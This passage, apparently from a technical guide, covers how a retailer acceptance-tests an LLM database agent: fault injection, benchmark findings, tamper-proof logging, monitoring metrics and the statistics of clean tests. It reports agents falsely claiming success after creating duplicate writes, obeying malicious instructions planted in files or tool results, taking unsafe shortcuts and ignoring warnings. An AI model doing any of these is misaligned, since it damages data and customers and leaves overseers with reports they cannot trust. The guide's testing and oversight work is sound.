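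A tester who injects faults also has to confirm that they occurred. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, put a proxy between agents and their tools to delay, drop or corrupt replies. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to include one, in some cases because the agent answered without calling a tool. Faults lowered the average task score by 60% across all 450 runs, and by 67% when those 55 were excluded.

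The tester should turn off each safeguard once and check that its test fails. Kaya and colleagues ran a similar check before their trials by damaging each database in known ways and confirming that their scoring program detected the damage.

### Why the agent's report is not evidence

Agents that damage data often leave no usable account of it. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, this happened in at least 20% of the trials where an agent damaged data, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. In Li's LIMBO tests, agents usually reported success after creating duplicates. The retailer therefore uses a script that saves every row, permission and setting before and after each test, then lists the differences. For a batch of 1,239 corrections, the script should find 1,239 new rows in each of `agent_operations` and `adjustments`, and no other changes.

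A delayed write could arrive after the agent has finished, so Li's simulator completes every outstanding request before it counts duplicates. The retailer also has to wait until no requests are outstanding before it makes its comparison.

A failure may also not show in the final state of the database. If the agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the balance is correct, but the customer paid twice for a while. A refused DROP command leaves no trace in the tables. The tester needs the server log to find either problem.

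Testers who judge by the final state can also blame the wrong party, as one trial by Kaya and colleagues shows. An agent with a read-only task on Valkey appeared to have deleted everything, although none of its statements could have done so. The agent had sent a script that never ended. Most likely, the script kept the server too busy to respond, the test harness restarted the server, and the server loaded an empty snapshot. The researchers had to infer this because the harness didn't log restarts. The retailer logs its own restarts and resets along with the agent's actions.

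Searching statements for dangerous words is a poor substitute for comparing the data. The scoring program in that study used word patterns to detect whether an agent had obeyed the planted note about cancelled orders. It missed eight trials on the search engine OpenSearch in which the agent overwrote the orders instead of deleting them.

### What current benchmarks test and found

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested database repair on live PostgreSQL servers. Its 106 scenarios cover seven kinds of task, and each starts from a restored snapshot with other work running on the server. An agent passes safely only if it measurably fixes the problem without breaking a safety rule. The tests covered six general models and two database agents based on GPT-5.5, in 848 runs.

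| Measure | Share of automated runs |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Problem fixed | 19.6% |
| Problem fixed safely | 12.4% |

More than a third of the successful repairs therefore seem to have broken a safety rule. The best system passed 17.9% of scenarios safely, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator. These models date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better. *DiagDBench* (2026) describes a more recent case study in which an agent using GPT-6 Astra spent ten rounds on a PostgreSQL server blocked by a long transaction. The agent inspected locks, cleaned up sessions and refreshed statistics, but performance improved only modestly.

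*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks, each in a separate sandbox. It judged each run by the commands the agent ran and the final state of its workspace. Fixed rules flagged harmful commands and changes, and a model could flag violations the rules had missed but could not remove any flags.

| Source of the danger | Tasks | Harmful runs, all models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
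|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in files or tool results | 289 | 70.1% | 43.7% | 64.0% |
| An unsafe shortcut to a legitimate goal | 186 | 68.3% | 60.2% | 60.6% |
| A warning in the project that the agent had to notice | 241 | 82.5% | 63.1% | 66.5% |

Across all SABER tasks, the rate of harm ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1, excluding runs in which the agent failed to do the task or refused it needlessly. With those runs included, Opus caused harm about 47% of the time. Every task contained a hazard, so the rates don't predict how often an agent causes harm in ordinary work. The sandboxes also lacked most of the permission controls of a production system. SABER is good evidence that agents need outside limits, particularly since warnings had so little effect, but it doesn't measure how well such limits work.

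Other tools test how agents handle faults. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool by Gou Tan and colleagues that intercepts replies from the model, not the database. Its 65 settings include errors, timeouts, empty replies and truncated text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered the scores of four multi-agent programming systems by 18 to 49 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Truncated replies did the most harm because they look valid and the next step uses them, whereas a system usually notices a crash and tries again.

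In the project's results, MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed sequence of steps, did worst with all four models, but the order of the other three systems changed. These results don't support the project's conclusion that a system's design determines how well it copes, or its claim that the four systems ranked the same with every model. Iannillo and colleagues provide better evidence that a stronger model isn't enough. They found that a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its normal score under faults than one with 20 billion, though they compared only two models from one family.

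Agents have the most trouble with faults that produce no error. In tests by Mazumder and Lia, five agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 scenarios with timeouts, errors, refused permissions or changed field names. For outdated, contradictory, wrong or empty data, the averages were 4.2 to 5.2. In one scenario, the user asked for India's latest population figure and the tool returned the one from 2011. Three of the five agents presented it as current. The acceptance test therefore needs more scenarios with wrong or outdated results than with obvious errors.

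### Safeguards without a benchmark

Many benchmarks for data agents leave out safeguards by design. The one by Ma and colleagues contains only questions that can be answered by reading data. *DSABench* (2026), which tests whether agents choose the right databases, excludes access control, changes to table structure and transactions across several systems. The table lists safeguards that no benchmark seems to test.

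| Safeguard | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits in the engine | Delayed or missing tool replies, by Iannillo and colleagues | Whether the query stops in the database |
| Notices on shortened SQL results | Jeffries's tests on a document archive | Whether agents with SQL then request the rest |
| Separate accounts for staging and production | Kaya and colleagues, with one account for both | Whether two accounts prevent the mix-up |
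| Restore of a busy database | Kaya and colleagues, with no new orders after the backup | How much recent work survives |
| Approvals with a deadline | Li's operator who never answers | Expired approvals and data that has changed since the request |

Nobody seems to have tested all of these safeguards together, and they can interfere with each other. A retry could use up the time left for an approval, or a filter could block the query that checks whether an uncertain write succeeded. The retailer's only evidence about such combinations will be its own acceptance test.

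### What to log, and where

The log has to allow someone to reconstruct a run without asking the agent. Three programs each record what they can observe directly:

| Record | Written by |
|---|---|
| Run number, the task it belongs to, and the person who made the request | Harness |
| Exact statement, account and server | Tool, before sending, and PostgreSQL |
| Duration and error code | PostgreSQL and the tool |
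| Rows produced or changed, and rows delivered | Tool |
| Text that the model received, including any cut and its notice | Harness |
| Each retry, its cause and its operation ID | Tool |
| Each approval request, with the saved statement, the answer, the time and the person | Harness |

PostgreSQL doesn't log successful statements by default, but an administrator can turn on this logging for one account by setting `log_min_duration_statement` to 0. An agent using an ordinary account can't change this setting, though it could change its own statement timeout. The server log also contains details that the tool doesn't receive, such as the text of both queries in a deadlock. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) reports that agents in a production system lacked this kind of evidence, which benchmarks normally supply in full.

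Every log record needs the number of the overall task it belongs to. Minmin Wu (2026) points out that permission checks on single queries don't control the total an agent retrieves when it splits its work into pages, retries and subtasks. Seven queries for 200 customers each could return the same 200 people seven times or 1,400 different people, and the row count would be the same.

The log belongs on a separate server where the agent has no account. The harness and the tool can add records but not change or delete them, and the PostgreSQL server sends its log there continuously. If the log server is unavailable, the harness blocks new writes to the retailer's database, because the retailer could not prove afterwards what had happened. Logged SQL statements often contain personal data, so the retailer also limits who can read the log and how long it keeps each record.

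The retailer can test the log by injecting a fault and asking an administrator to identify it from the records alone. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses this method in 275 runs and removes every label that would reveal the fault. The task can be hard; AgentChaos reports that only 4.3% of diagnoses of truncation, the most harmful fault, were correct.

### Measures during use

Once the agent is working on live data, the retailer calculates a few measures each month. The numbers here are invented.

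| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation without notice | shortened results without a notice ÷ all shortened results | 6 ÷ 2,400 = 0.25% |
| Duplicate writes per thousand | 1,000 × (writes that took effect − intended writes) ÷ intended writes | 1,000 × (4,003 − 4,000) ÷ 4,000 = 0.75 |
| Escalations that changed the decision | requests that a person rejected or altered ÷ requests answered | 9 ÷ 60 = 15% |
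| Unanswered escalations | expired requests ÷ requests sent | 6 ÷ 66 = 9% |
| Unnecessary cancellations | cancelled queries that finish under a longer limit ÷ cancelled queries tested again | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |

The harness may cut the tool's text again, so the tool can't find every missing notice. The harness therefore compares the text from the tool with the text that the model received. To find duplicates, the retailer counts charges per return in the payment system. If the model made a correction under a new operation ID, counting IDs would include it as another intended write.

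If reviewers change few decisions, the agent's requests may be good, or the reviewers may be approving them without reading. The retailer can find out by adding requests with known mistakes, which the harness never carries out, even if they are approved. If reviewers reject 11 of 20, their catch rate is 55%, and this measured rate can replace the guess for r in the escalation rule. But with only 20 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

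### How little a clean test proves

The limit of about 3/n for n trials without a mistake, which the retailer used in its escalation rule, comes from a short calculation. With 300 independent trials and a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

```text
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
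```

An agent that performs 5,000 tasks a year could therefore fail 50 times and still be consistent with a perfect test.

This calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. If the 300 trials are 12 tasks with 25 runs each, an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add little evidence about how it would handle a thirteenth task. A common approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if runs of the same task always end the same way.

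| Correlation between runs of a task | Equivalent independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

A test without failures can't show which row applies, because every run ended the same way. Other studies suggest that the correlation can be high. In the MySQL trials by Kaya and colleagues with the default account, 15.3% of 432 runs lost data. The 95% interval is 12.2% to 19.0% if the runs are treated as independent, but 7.2% to 25.0% if the calculation allows for repeats of the same task. About 63 independent runs would give an interval that wide.

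The retailer should therefore spend its testing budget on many different tasks, repeating each only a few times to check whether the agent is consistent. The scripted tests don't need these repeats, because a script that checks whether the agent's account can drop a table will give the same result until someone changes the permissions.

For that reason, the retailer repeats the scripted tests after every change to the tool, the server or the accounts. A new model or prompt also requires new live trials, because the old trials tested a different agent. AWS recommends injecting faults at least monthly, practising with the operations staff every quarter and blocking a release that fails. It gives no data to support those intervals, but they are reasonable for a system that changes often.

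Restores can run automatically. Brent Ozar (2019) describes a long-standing practice in which a separate server restores the production backup, checks it for corruption and reports the result to the administrator. The retailer also checks that the latest orders are present, because a backup can be free of corruption but out of date. As AWS suggests, the retailer turns every real incident into a new test, since a list of tests written in advance covers only the failures that somebody thought of.
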